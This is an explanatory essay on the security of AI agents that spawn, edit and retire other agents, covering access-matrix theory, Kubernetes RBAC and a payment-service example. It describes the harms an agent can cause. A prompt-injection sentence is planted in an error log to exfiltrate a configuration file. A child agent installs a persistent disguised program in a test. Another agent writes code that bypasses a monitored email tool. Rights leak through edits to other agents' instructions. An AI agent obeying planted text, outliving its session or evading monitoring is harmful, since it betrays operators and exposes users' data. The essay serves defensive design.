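# Agents that create, modify and deactivate other agents: risks, risk scoring and permissions

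## What does it mean for one agent to create, change or retire another?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads a task and writes a request, such as to open a file or run a command. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. Since about 2022, developers have connected such systems to files, command lines, the web, long-term notes and schedules. Many agents can now start other agents, rewrite the instructions that they or other agents work from, and shut agents down. These actions are called creation, modification and deactivation, and together they are the lifecycle operations. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined five widely used agent systems and found that all five could run subagents, at least in part.

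*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) opens with a coding agent that has to repair a production service, meaning one that customers are using. The agent creates one child to find the fault and another to draft a patch. Most of the work happens in throwaway copies of the code, until an agent in one branch asks for access to a secret or for permission to deploy. To extend the example, suppose that the service takes card payments and that a third child checks the patch. The agent that received the task is the parent, and its descendants are its children and any agents they create in turn.

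### What an agent consists of

Li and colleagues describe a language model as a function from a sequence of tokens (word fragments) to a probability distribution over the next token. On its own, the model has no side effects and no lasting state. The runtime, which many developers call the harness, adds both by storing the conversation and carrying out the model's requests. It can also refuse those requests.

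*Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a small system split between about 3,100 lines of local code and a model behind a remote service. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the local code sends it the whole context each time. The agent therefore works from text that a program has assembled, and anyone who can edit that text can change the agent.

| Part | What it is | For the child that writes the patch |
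|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that produces the next request | The same model as the parent's |
| Instructions | Standing text that goes to the model with every call | Keep the patch small; run the tests before reporting |
| Memory | The conversation so far, plus notes that the runtime loads back in later | The first child's diagnosis; notes on the codebase |
| Tools | Operations that the runtime will carry out on request | Read files, edit files, run tests |
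| Credentials | Keys and tokens that make other systems accept a request | A key to a copy of the code, none to production |
| Budget | A cap on turns, tokens, time or money | Forty turns, say |

Commercial products package these parts in much the same way. In Anthropic's *Define your agent*, an agent is a saved configuration that bundles a model, a system prompt (the standing instructions), tools, connections to outside tool servers, and "skills" (packaged know-how for particular jobs). Credentials are better kept elsewhere. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an older arrangement in which the agent and the code it executed were kept alongside the user's credentials. The newer arrangement separates the runtime from the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the code executes, and keeps the credentials out of the sandbox.

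Copying an agent and copying its permissions are different acts. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's body (its files, prompts, skills and configuration) from the authority allocated to it. Someone can install the same body twice, or restore it after an administrator has revoked its permissions, and the files will be identical each time. Because the files can't show what the agent is allowed to do, its permissions have to be kept in a separate record. The set of permissions in that record is the agent's grant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the record name the particular agent, its operator, the person or process that authorized it, its tools, the scope of its task and its expiry, and state whether it may create subagents.

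### The three operations

Creating an agent adds a new holder of authority. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) presents a formal model in which an agent with the "spawn" capability may add another agent to the network as its child. The child receives a role, a set of capabilities, a lifespan and a memory setting, which determines whether it gets all of its parent's memory, a selection or none.

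Zhu and Wang propose a rule for permissions when an agent forks: "Forking creates principals, not authority." A principal is anything that can hold permissions, and the rule means that children divide their parent's permissions instead of each getting a full copy. Current products do not appear to divide permissions by default. Li and colleagues ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) in three permission modes each, and in all 45 runs a child could write outside the project directory if and only if its parent could. They tested only that permission, with one underlying model. A user can restrict a child manually. For example, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a field that lists the only tools a given subagent may use.

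Modifying an agent means changing an existing holder, and any row of the table can change. On Anthropic's hosted platform, each change to an agent's configuration creates a new numbered version, and the old versions are kept. In Claude Code, a subagent's definition is a text file. According to Anthropic, the runtime detects an edit within seconds and uses the new text at the next delegation. An agent that can write to the directory containing these files can therefore modify other agents by editing them.

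Memory can change between sessions too. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a feature called "dreaming" that reorganizes what agents have stored, either automatically or after a person has reviewed the changes. An agent can also gain capabilities without any change to its own files. Surapani and colleagues point out that when a tool server adds or redefines a tool, every agent connected to it can do something new, so they want such changes to require new approval.

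Self-modification is when an agent modifies itself. In a mild case, the agent writes a note to its own memory. Suppose the patch-writing child records that the payment tests are unreliable and that failures in them are safe to ignore. If the user has switched on subagent memory, Claude Code puts the opening of a subagent's memory file (up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes) into that subagent's system prompt. Li and colleagues found that in all three products they tested, text that an agent wrote to a project or user memory file became part of the model's input in the next session. The child's successor would therefore start work with the note as a rule.

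All of these are changes to text, tools or code. Changing the model's weights, the numbers that training sets inside the network, is different. An edit to the instructions takes effect at the next call, and a person can read the difference and undo it. Changing the weights takes further training, and nobody can tell what the change means by reading the new numbers. In an arrangement like Quine's, the weights are also on a provider's servers, where the agent can't reach them, so it could at most switch to another model. Surapani and colleagues exclude tampering with weights from their threat model, except where it bears directly on permissions at run time, but they include poisoned memory. That boundary seems right for a review of permissions, though theories about agents that build successors have to cover changes to weights as well as to text, tools and code.

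Deactivating an agent should end its authority. Under the default policy of Cai and colleagues, only an agent's direct parent, or the main agent at the root of the tree, may terminate it. Some forms of deactivation are partial or reversible. Archiving an agent on Anthropic's platform is irreversible and blocks new sessions, but existing sessions can continue. In Claude Code, a message from the parent restarts a subagent that the parent stopped, but not one that the user stopped. Surapani and colleagues propose four states (registered, active, suspended and retired), partly to distinguish withdrawing an agent's authority from deleting the records that an investigator would need. Credentials are easy to overlook. A static key works for anyone who has it, so if the patch-writing child has copied one into a file, the key still works after the child is deactivated.

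Some changes combine these operations. For the purpose of permissions, Zhu and Wang treat an agent that rewrites its own code and restarts as a successor with its own identity. Their scheme retires the old agent and activates the new one in a single indivisible step, because two separate steps would leave both live if the system crashed in between. A rollback to an earlier version also produces a new agent. It restores the old files but not the old permissions, and any budget the earlier version had already spent stays spent.

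### Temporary children and standing agents

The child agents in the payment example are temporary, and each one does a single job, reports and ends. An agent that checks the payment queue every night is persistent. Cai and colleagues note that the two kinds fail in different ways. An agent that keeps a conversation open accumulates context, so one bad sentence can stay in that context from turn to turn. A short-lived agent doesn't retain context between jobs, but it starts from a fixed prompt, and if someone has corrupted that prompt, every copy of the agent is corrupted from the start.

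A running agent is distinct from the definition it was created from. Claude Code accepts definitions that last for one session and definitions saved to disk for all later sessions. A temporary child agent can come from a permanent definition, which remains after the child ends. Editing that definition affects children created from it later.

### How far the Unix comparison goes

For five decades, operating systems have dealt with programs that start other programs, and Unix has a few terms for this. A process is a running program with its own number and memory and the permissions of some user. It can call *fork* to create a child process, *exec* to replace the program it is running with another, and *exit* to end, leaving a small number that its parent can read to find out whether it succeeded.

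Ke makes each agent a Unix process. A child created by fork gets its own mission, a private copy of its parent's settings (the environment variables) and, by default, access to the same files. An agent whose context is filling up saves its progress and uses exec to replace itself with a fresh copy that has the same process number and mission but an empty conversation. In one run on a long document, this happened nine times. In another trial, an agent had to search 1,000 files in only eight turns, so it forked ten workers, some of which forked again, for a total of 36 sessions on three levels. Ke presents these runs as demonstrations that the design works and makes no claim about performance.

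The comparison with operating-system processes works well for numbering, isolation and resource limits, which the kernel enforces from outside the process, but much less well for inheritance. An ordinary child process inherits files and settings, and its program code fixes what it will do with them. A file full of commands has no effect on a program that only counts lines. An agent has no such fixed code between the text it receives and what it does. If a child agent inherits its parent's conversation, it receives the parent's conclusions, half-finished plans and standing rules in the same stream as its own orders. These are "beliefs" only in the sense that they are statements in the context that the agent acts on, but that is enough to cause trouble. If the parent has wrongly decided that the payment fault lies in currency conversion, a child with the full history starts from the same assumption.

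Products let the developer choose how much of this to pass on. An ordinary Claude Code subagent starts with a fresh context. What Anthropic calls a "fork" receives the whole conversation and the same instructions, tools and model. This is closer to the original Unix fork, where the child begins with a copy of its parent's memory. Even a fresh subagent always inherits something, because its parent writes its task message.

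Ke finds a related gap in how actions are undone, since Unix has no way to revise an agent's files and its conclusions separately. Ke worries that an agent will lose useful lessons when its actions are rolled back. Retiring a faulty agent raises the opposite concern, because removing its files leaves its conclusions in any descendants that inherited them.

### Planted instructions and narrow permissions

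Outsiders can also exploit an agent that receives instructions and other text in the same stream. Suppose somebody making a payment enters, in the customer name field, a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to send the service's configuration file to an outside address. The payment fails, the sentence is recorded in the error log, and the child agent diagnosing the failure reads the log. If the child agent follows the planted sentence as an instruction, that is prompt injection. Li and colleagues attribute this weakness to the system prompt, the user's request, tool output and file contents all going into one model, which cannot tell them apart.

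This attack doesn't require a stolen password, because the child agent uses permissions it really holds on behalf of someone who holds none. Security researchers have long known this as the confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way around authorization as well as a flaw in the model. In their scheme, a model's output is treated as a proposal, and the surrounding system decides whether to act on it.

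The classical precaution is least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions that its job requires. The diagnosing child needs to read logs. It does not need to send data to outside addresses, and without that permission the planted sentence gets the attacker nothing, even if the child is completely taken in. The difficulty with agents is that nobody knows in advance exactly what a job will require, which is the reason for having an agent do it. (The permission rules that try to cope with this have a section of their own below.)

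Least privilege limits an agent's authority, which is what it may do, without changing its ability, which is what it is competent to do. The patch-writing child may know every command needed to put new code into production and still be unable to do it because it holds no key. An incompetent agent with the key could do it. Wang makes the same distinction between "delegating work" and "delegating the right to act". In the payment example, one branch asks for the right to deploy after the patch has been written and the checking child has passed it. If the runtime agrees, only the agent's grant changes. Its model, instructions and skill stay the same, but from then on a mistake in the patch can charge real customers twice.

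## Why is the right to create or edit agents riskier than the right to use a tool?

A tool call uses authority that an agent already holds. When the patch-writing child runs the payment tests, the runtime checks that the child's grant allows it to run tests, then carries out the request and leaves the grant unchanged. Creating, editing or retiring an agent changes who holds authority, or what sort of agent holds it, so it changes the outcome of later permission checks. If the parent starts a fourth child and gives it a deployment key, every later deployment request from that child will pass.

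A wrong edit to an agent's instructions affects every call the agent makes from then on, while a wrong tool call does its damage once, though that damage may be large (a single call can delete a customer database). Suppose an agent that checks a payment queue makes 200 calls a night, and an edit adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action to each call. A test of a few dozen calls would almost certainly miss the problem. Over 30 nights the agent makes 6,000 calls, and if the chances are independent, the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.9999^6000, or about 45%. Whoever approves a lifecycle operation therefore has much less idea of what they are approving than someone who approves a tool call, even though some tool calls can do more harm.

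### Approvals that go out of date

An agent's capabilities can change after an operator approves it, which Surapani and colleagues call the moving-target authorization problem. The operator approves an agent with a particular model, prompt and set of tools, but the agent can then install a plugin, connect itself to a new tool server, rewrite its system prompt or load a newly trained version of the model. It still makes requests under the same name and approval. A coding agent that installs an arbitrary package can then do anything the package can do. A browser agent that adds an extension may gain access to the cookies that keep a user logged in.

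An agent that can write and run code doesn't need a special "modify" tool to change what it can do. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that writes a small helper function to send email directly, bypassing the email tool that its operator monitors. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues called this an emerging concern because most agents in large companies could not run arbitrary code. Coding agents routinely run code. Kaptein and colleagues add that an agent that can write code can, in principle, use it to bypass any safety check that runs inside the agent's own process.

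Prompt injection makes the problem worse. The effect of a planted sentence that causes one bad action ends with that action, but Surapani and colleagues point out that one that causes an agent to extend itself widens what the agent can do for the rest of the session. Human approval only partly solves this. As Kaptein and colleagues put it, approval settles whether one action is acceptable when it is proposed. A person who approves "install this package" sees one command, but the consequences come from later commands that nobody has proposed yet.

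One remedy is to tie an agent's approval to its configuration. Surapani and colleagues suggest binding the agent's credentials to a hash (a short code computed from data) of its system prompt, model identifier, tool list and memory. Any change alters the hash and invalidates the credentials, so the agent needs a new authorization. Some computers do something similar at startup, called measured boot. But an agent's prompts and memory are prose, so correcting a typo changes an ordinary hash just as deleting a safety rule does, and an agent that takes notes would repeatedly invalidate its own credentials. They acknowledge that the hashing has to be "meaningful" but offer no method. A version that covers the model, prompt and tools looks practical, but a strict version that includes memory probably isn't.

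### The access matrix

Computer scientists studied a form of this problem fifty years ago, with users and files in place of agents. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system's permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, which can act, and each column is an object, which subjects can act on. Every subject is also an object, since one subject can have rights over another. The cell P[s, o] contains the rights that subject s has to object o, such as "read" or "own".

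The table changes only through commands. A command first tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells, and if they all are, it carries out a fixed list of steps. There are six possible steps, which the paper calls primitive operations:

- enter a right into a cell
- delete a right from a cell
- create a subject
- create an object
- destroy a subject
- destroy an object

An ordinary tool call uses none of the six operations that change the access matrix. The runtime just reads a cell to check whether the call is allowed. Creating an agent uses "create subject", usually followed by several "enter" steps in the same command. A new subject starts with an empty row, so creation alone gives nobody any authority, and the "enter" steps grant it. Deactivating an agent uses "destroy subject", which removes its row and column.

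Editing an existing agent differs from creating one because the existing agent's row already has rights in it. Harrison and colleagues model a similar case, which they call indirect access, where a subject with an "indirect read" right to a second subject can read whatever the second one can read. In much the same way, an agent that can rewrite another agent's instructions can use all of that agent's rights, not only its read rights.

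The payment example fits in a small matrix. The subjects are the parent, the patch-writing child and the checking child. The objects are the same three agents and the production service. There are two rights. "Own" lets an agent grant the other right, and "edit" lets it change an object, either by rewriting an agent's instructions or by deploying code to production. Suppose that the parent has given the checker the right to deploy once the tests pass, and that the writer happens to be able to edit the directory holding the checker's instructions.

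| | Parent | Writer | Checker | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parent** | none | own | own | own |
| **Writer** | none | none | edit | none |
| **Checker** | none | none | none | edit |

A reviewer who wants to know whether the writer can deploy code will see that the last cell in the writer's row, for production, is empty. But the writer can edit the checker, and the checker can edit production. A command for indirect access tests those two cells and, because both contain "edit", enters "edit" in the writer's cell for production. The writer can now deploy, even though no single grant in the table looks unreasonable.

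### The safety question

Harrison and colleagues ask whether someone can detect such outcomes in advance. Given a starting table and a set of commands, a right can leak if some sequence of those commands puts it in a cell that did not contain it before. The starting table is safe for that right if no sequence does this.

Most leaks are harmless, because sharing files means giving people rights they didn't have. The paper therefore suggests removing trusted subjects from the table before asking whether a right can leak, so that the answer covers only what untrusted subjects can cause. Deciding who is trusted is harder with agents. The parent agent owns production and would never knowingly give an attacker access, but it also reads error logs, which may contain an attacker's instructions. A cautious analysis would therefore remove only the human users and the runtime.

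In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li note that "before" in the definition of a leak could mean just before the leak or at the very start. On the first reading, a right leaks even if the command that enters it deletes it again at once. On the second, which they prefer and think Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman intended, the right has to remain in the table after the command ends. The second reading is more natural for most purposes, but the first fits better for an agent that briefly borrows the right to deploy, since one deployment is enough to charge customers twice.

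For a table of fixed size, a program can answer the question by brute force. The payment matrix has 3 × 4 = 12 cells, and each cell has four possible states (neither right, either one, or both), so there are 4^12 = 16,777,216 possible tables. A laptop can start from the table above, apply every applicable command, and repeat this with each new table until no more appear.

In general there are 2^(rights × subjects × objects) possible tables. One more child makes it 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. Ten agents and one production service make it 2^220, a 67-digit number that is finite but too large to search by brute force. If agents can create agents without limit, the number of tables is unlimited too, and a search that has found no leak so far could still find one later.

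### Why no general test exists

An endless search doesn't by itself show that the problem is unsolvable, since a cleverer method might avoid the search. Harrison and colleagues proved that no method works for all systems. Their proof uses the Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed list of rules. It was already known that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. The proof builds a permission system that imitates any given machine:

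1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol written in a cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself. If cell 3 contains an X, subject 3 has the right "X" to subject 3.
3. The machine's current state becomes a right as well, and only the subject under the machine's reading head has it.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. The command checks for the right state and symbol, deletes them, enters the new symbol, and enters the new state at the neighbouring subject.
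5. When the head moves past the last cell used so far, the command creates a new subject, gives it the "blank" right and marks it as the new end of the tape.

At most one command can apply at any moment, so the permission system reproduces the machine's steps exactly. The right that stands for the final state appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide safety for every permission system could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

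Step 5 creates new subjects. Without them, the tape has a fixed length and the system is finite again. The proof also doesn't need unusual permissions. Its commands test and change a few cells, as any runtime does when it starts a child with some of its parent's rights.

A designer might still hope to find a separate algorithm for each system. That fails too. By imitating a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program, the authors obtain one fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can sort all the safe starting tables from the unsafe ones. (Undecidability comes up again in the theory of agents that accept correction, in the section on successors below.)

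Tripunitara and Li found two mistakes of some importance in the 1976 paper. They repaired a proof about a restricted class of systems and replaced an argument linking two versions of the safety question. The main result still holds, and they extended it to the narrower question that an operator would usually ask, which is whether a particular agent can ever get a particular right to a particular object.

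### Systems that can be checked

Restricting the commands can make the question answerable. The lecture slides *Decidability* (2014) list several of the cases below, and the 1976 paper proves three of them.

| What the commands may do | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| Anything in the 1976 model | No |
| Everything except delete and destroy | No |
| Everything except create | Yes, but probably in exponential time |
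| Only one primitive operation per command | Yes |
| Test only one cell per command, and never destroy | Yes |
| Follow the fixed take-grant rules, including create | Yes, in linear time |

The system in the second row is undecidable even though it never takes anything away, which is a little surprising because one might expect trouble to come from rights that appear and disappear.

Removing creation makes the safety question decidable, but it can still be hard to answer. Harrison and colleagues show that it is then complete for polynomial space, which means it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. They apply this result to real machines, which can hold only a limited number of objects. An operator who caps a system at 50 agents can therefore answer the safety question in principle, but may not be able to in practice.

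Limiting each command to one operation rules out nearly everything people want from agents. A command that creates a child can't also give it a right, because that would be a second operation. A later command can't pick out the new child either, because commands identify subjects only by the rights in their rows and columns, and the child has none. The paper describes systems with this limit as "not terribly realistic", and even its own model of creating a file in Unix takes two operations.

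The take-grant model, which Lipton and Snyder analysed in 1977, instead allows creation but fixes the rules by which rights move. Subjects and objects are points in a diagram, and rights are labelled arrows between them. An agent with a "take" arrow to another can acquire any right the other has, and an agent with a "grant" arrow can give the other any right it holds itself. An agent can also create a new point with any rights over it, or drop rights it holds.

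Creation still matters under these rules, because it opens routes that the original diagram doesn't show. Suppose the checker has the right to deploy and a "take" arrow to the writer. The writer has no "take" arrow to the checker, and the checker has no "grant" arrow to the writer, so it looks as though the right can't get from one to the other. But if the two act together, four steps are enough:

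1. The writer creates a scratch agent, with "take" and "grant" over it.
2. The checker takes from the writer the right to grant to the scratch agent.
3. The checker grants the right to deploy to the scratch agent.
4. The writer takes the right to deploy from the scratch agent.

The right has travelled backwards along the arrow through a new child. The checker has to cooperate, but a planted instruction could make it do so. The model is still easy to analyse because such detours always work. If every point in the diagram can act, a right can pass along any unbroken chain of take and grant arrows, whichever way they point. An algorithm only has to look for a chain, which takes time proportional to the size of the diagram. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter from the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, dates both the undecidability proof and the first linear-time result (by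 Jones, Lipton and Snyder) to 1976.

Take-grant gives up some flexibility. GlobalSpec's *Access Control Systems* notes that it can't express everything the 1976 model can. For example, it can't express the rule "the checker may deploy only if the tests passed and a person signed off", because its rules for moving rights are the same for everyone.

Later researchers looked for the boundary between the two. In a 1992 paper (listed in *The safety problem in access control*), Ravi Sandhu studied a model in which each subject has a type. He proved that safety is undecidable in this model when creation can run in a cycle, meaning that one type can create a second type that can create the first. Coding agents and research agents form such a cycle if each can start the other.

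### What undecidability leaves open

The theorem rules out an algorithm that can decide whether any given system is safe, but it may still be possible to know whether a particular agent platform is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the theorem to a known result about grammars, the rules that define programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, meaning that some sentence has two readings. Yet people have proved particular grammars unambiguous, and a standard test covers most programming languages. Harrison and colleagues think their result only means that people verifying operating systems must work on restricted or individual cases, as those people "undoubtedly" knew already.

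In discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who may use it. *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, by Li and Tripunitara, disputes the common belief, which grew out of the theorem, that safety is undecidable for all such systems. The paper gives an algorithm that decides safety for one well-known discretionary scheme, by Graham and Denning, in time proportional to the cube of the input's size.

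A safety proof can be very short and require no search, even with unlimited creation. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, a user called alice owns a file called myFile. Subjects can create new subjects and files without limit and can transfer ownership. Only one command can give someone the right to read a file, and the giver must already have that right. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody ever will, however many subjects alice creates, because the first person to receive it would have to get it from someone who already had it.

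That example is a good guide for designing agent runtimes. The proof works because the rule for passing on a right has the same simple form everywhere, and no other command can introduce the right. It covers every possible sequence of commands, so it holds whether or not the model behind an agent is competent, honest or following a planted instruction. However, the table must be complete. If an agent can send email through a helper function that the table leaves out, the proof doesn't apply to the actual system.

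The table also doesn't record where information goes. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank whose advisory and trading agents must not share certain information. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, whose reply contains related material. Each agent stays within its permissions, but their combined actions violate the restriction.

### The same problem in Kubernetes

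Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs on a group of machines, called a cluster. Its designers had to decide how to handle users and programs that can create other programs and edit permissions. Administrators define roles, which are lists of permissions, and use bindings to assign the roles to people or to service accounts, which are identities for programs. Many roles apply within a single namespace, or partition of the cluster.

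Kubernetes' main rule, like the one that keeps alice's file unreadable, stops users who can edit permissions from exceeding their own. According to *Using RBAC Authorization*, a user can create or edit a role only if the user already has every permission in it, over at least the same part of the cluster. For example, a user who cannot list Secrets (stored passwords and keys) across the cluster cannot create a cluster-wide role that permits it. The same rule applies to bindings, which assign roles, so the user can't get around it by assigning someone an existing role with that permission.

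Two permissions create deliberate exceptions. A user with the "escalate" permission can write roles containing permissions that the user lacks, and a user with the "bind" permission can assign such roles. Administrators can narrow the "bind" permission, as in a Kubernetes example where a user may assign only three named roles within a single namespace. A built-in group of superusers makes the first grants, when no ordinary user has any permissions to pass on. The Kubernetes 1.35 guide *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns administrators against adding people to that group, because its members bypass every permission check.

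Permission to create a workload, meaning a program for the cluster to run, can extend a user's access without editing any role. A new program can run under any service account in its namespace, so Kubernetes warns that anyone who can create programs there implicitly has the access of all those accounts. The program can also load the namespace's Secrets, so a user who can't read a password directly can start a program that reads it. If the user can run a program in privileged mode, it may gain control of the machine it runs on. The guide concludes that boundaries within a namespace are weak and that things needing different levels of trust belong in different namespaces.

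This gap is easy to reproduce in an agent runtime. Suppose the runtime checks that a parent never gives a child more access than it has itself, but also lets the parent choose which saved agent definition the child will run. If one of those definitions comes with a deployment key, a parent without that key can deploy by starting that child. The check doesn't prevent this because it covers only the access the parent grants, not the access that comes with the definition.

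The guide also gives two smaller warnings about permissions that change after someone has granted them. A wildcard permission covers every type of object in the cluster, including types that don't exist yet. This is the moving-target problem again, except that the resources change instead of the agent. And if someone creates an account with the same name as a deleted user, the new account can inherit the deleted user's rights, because Kubernetes can keep the old assignments, whereas destroying a subject in the 1976 model clears its row.

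### Is a child in a sandbox just a function call?

A developer could fairly object that most child agents are nothing like this. For example, a parent agent might need a summary of a log file. The runtime starts a child in a sandbox with a copy of the log, no network connection, no credentials and no ability to start further agents. The child returns 200 words and ends. A program that calls a function to summarize text does the same thing, and that call doesn't require special permission.

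The objection is right about that child. The runtime has created a subject with an almost empty row in the matrix and no command that could add rights to that row. The parent has delegated work but not the right to act. The child's summary might carry a planted instruction from the log back to the parent, but so would a tool that printed the log. Penalizing the parent heavily for creating this child would discourage a useful habit, because reading risky text in a sandbox is safer than reading it with access to a deployment key.

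The objection is weaker, though, if the parent can choose the sandbox's settings, the credentials inside it or the definition the child runs, because the sandbox then limits the child only as far as the parent allows. The Kubernetes guide similarly recommends that the cluster itself enforce an isolation standard when an administrator doesn't fully trust people who can create programs to create isolated ones. The number of children also needs a limit. Even harmless objects can use up a cluster's memory if someone creates enough of them, so the guide suggests quotas.

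Some ordinary tools can also be used to create or edit agents. A tool that writes files can edit an agent's instructions if they are in a file it can reach. A tool that runs shell commands can install a package or start another agent without using the runtime's own "create agent" function. Similarly, in Kubernetes, permission to "get" one particular resource looks read-only but lets a user run commands in every program on a machine.

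A runtime that requires approval for every use of the "create agent" function will therefore stop the log-summarizing child and miss the shell command. It would be better to base approval on what each request can change. Starting a child with no credentials, in a sandbox that the parent can't alter, doesn't change anyone's authority. But in the payment example, adding one line to the checking child's instructions is enough to give the patch-writing child control of production.

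## What goes wrong when an agent creates another agent?

Cai and colleagues begin where most studies of prompt injection end. They assume that an attacker already controls one agent and ask whether its children carry the damage further. In their tests, published in May 2026, a new agent could start with everything its parent had read and hold tools that its job didn't need. The tests also showed an agent relying on information that another agent had since changed. (One child could terminate another as well, which the section on shutdown takes up.)

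### Rules for memory and tools

The paper's model arranges agents in a tree, in which each child has one parent. An agent has two kinds of permission. Its capabilities determine how it can interact with other agents and people, such as by creating a child, delegating to it or talking to the user. Its role, such as planning or testing, determines which tools, skills and outside services it can reach. In the payment example, the checking child might have only the capability to report to its parent, while its role lets it run the tests.

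Two rules apply when a parent *a* creates a child *b*. If m stands for an agent's memory, the memory rule depends on the child's setting:

- m(b) ⊆ m(a) if the child may inherit everything
- m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) if it may inherit a selection, where σ(a, b) is the part of m(a) that the parent selects
- m(b) = ∅ if it may inherit nothing

Under the resource rule, a child agent b may access only the resources its role allows: Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)). Here ρ(b) is the child's role, and τ lists the resources for each role.

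A runtime can follow both rules and still spread an attack. Under full inheritance, copying a planted sentence along with everything else breaks no rule. Under partial inheritance the parent makes the selection, and the parent may be the agent that the attacker controls. The resource rule compares the child with its role and not with its parent, so a parent could gain access by creating a child with a more powerful role. This is the gap that saved agent definitions opened in the previous section. (Cai and colleagues close it with a capability registry, which the section on permission rules describes.)

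### The child starts with its parent's memory

Most of the tests used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. Cai and colleagues installed version 3.13 in an isolated container and kept most of the default settings, but turned on command-line access.

To test inheritance, the researchers gave the main agent a harmless rule to report the contents of a particular file whenever a message contained a certain keyword. They then had it create a child whose only job was to tell jokes about history. Nobody mentioned the rule or the file to the child. The researchers changed the file's contents and sent the child the keyword, and it reported the new contents. It must therefore have inherited the rule itself, since an answer copied from the parent's conversation would have been out of date.

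The researchers wrote this rule, but an attacker's instruction in the same conversation would be passed on the same way. If every creation copies the whole memory, text that reaches the root agent's memory also reaches every descendant created afterwards. Those descendants may not follow the instruction. If a model follows a certain planted sentence one time in 20, the chance that at least one of ten descendants follows it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, assuming the chances are independent. They probably aren't, because the descendants may run the same model on much the same text, so 40% is a rough guide at best.

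Cai and colleagues propose dividing the parent's memory into segments, labelling each by sensitivity, and giving the child only the segments its role is cleared to see. The joke-telling child would then never receive the file rule. But every segment has to be labelled correctly as the agent stores it, and they leave that to future work. Sensitivity also seems the wrong property for stopping planted text. An error log, for example, isn't especially secret, and the diagnosing child has to read it. A label recording whether an outsider could have written the text would work better.

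### The child has tools that its role doesn't need

OpenClaw 3.13 gave a child agent every available tool except four for managing sessions. The child could therefore use file access, the web browser, installed plugins and, in this setup, the command line.

In the test, a child session whose opening task had nothing to do with running commands ran a disguised program and set it to start whenever the user logged in. The runtime didn't block this or ask for confirmation, and the program would have remained after the child session ended. This shows that the child's role placed no limit on its tools. But the researchers gave the instructions themselves and had enabled the command line, so the test isn't evidence that a stranger could take over a default installation.

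In the version tested, the child also received its parent's login profiles as a fallback. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, in a copy from September 2026, describes a similar arrangement. A subagent's own profile takes precedence over a shared one where they conflict, but the shared profiles are always available to it, and OpenClaw doesn't yet support full isolation of credentials between agents.

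### Corrections don't reach the child

A child agent inherits a snapshot of its parent's memory. The two agents usually run at the same time, and nothing keeps their memories in sync after the child starts. If the user tells the parent that an earlier instruction was wrong, the child keeps following that instruction. Similarly, if an attacker plants a sentence in the parent's memory, deleting it there doesn't remove it from children that already have a copy. Giving each child a smaller selection of the parent's memory doesn't solve this, because that selection can also go out of date.

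The experiment on this point tested a slightly different case, in which the main agent checked that a shared file contained the word "SAFE" and recorded a pass. Meanwhile, a child agent replaced the word with "COMPROMISED". The record still showed a pass, and neither agent learned what the other had done. Any two programs that share a file can fail in this way, so the test is weak evidence about inherited memory in particular. The claim about retracted instructions rests on the argument in the previous paragraph, which is hard to dispute when the runtime cannot send the child a correction.

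Cai and colleagues suggest a shared log where the parent records every update and withdrawal. The child checks this log before acting on anything it remembers. They admit that a model may respond unpredictably to such a notice, so in a stronger version the runtime blocks any action that relies on outdated information. This looks practical for files, because the runtime can compare version numbers. For a sentence in a long conversation, the runtime would have to identify which actions depend on it, and no simple record contains that information.

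A child agent's permissions can also become outdated. When OpenClaw creates a child while handling a person's request, the child takes a snapshot of the tool policy that applies to that person. According to OpenClaw, a child that runs without new messages from outside keeps the snapshot even if an administrator later tightens the person's policy. The current global restrictions, sandbox restrictions and nesting limit still apply. An administrator who wants to restrict a running child therefore needs to know which settings affect it.

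### A planted sentence in the payment tree

The sentence planted in the payment service's error log to request the configuration file shows how these failures combine. The table shows whose memory contains the sentence after each event if the runtime copies the parent's whole conversation into each new child.

| Event | Parent | Diagnosing child | Patch-writing child | Checking child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
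| The diagnosing child reads the log | No | Yes | Not yet created | Not yet created |
| It reports, quoting the log, and ends | Yes | Ended | Not yet created | Not yet created |
| The parent creates the patch-writing child | Yes | Ended | Yes | Not yet created |
| The user deletes the sentence from the parent's memory | No | Ended | Yes | Not yet created |
| The parent creates the checking child | No | Ended | Yes | No |
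| The patch-writing child reports, quoting its notes, and ends | Yes | Ended | Ended | No |

The sentence has no effect in the diagnosing child because that agent has no outside connection. The patch-writing child may well have one, perhaps to download software packages. If so, it is the first agent with both the sentence and permission to connect outside. The user's correction comes too late for that child, and the child's report then puts the sentence back into the parent's memory.

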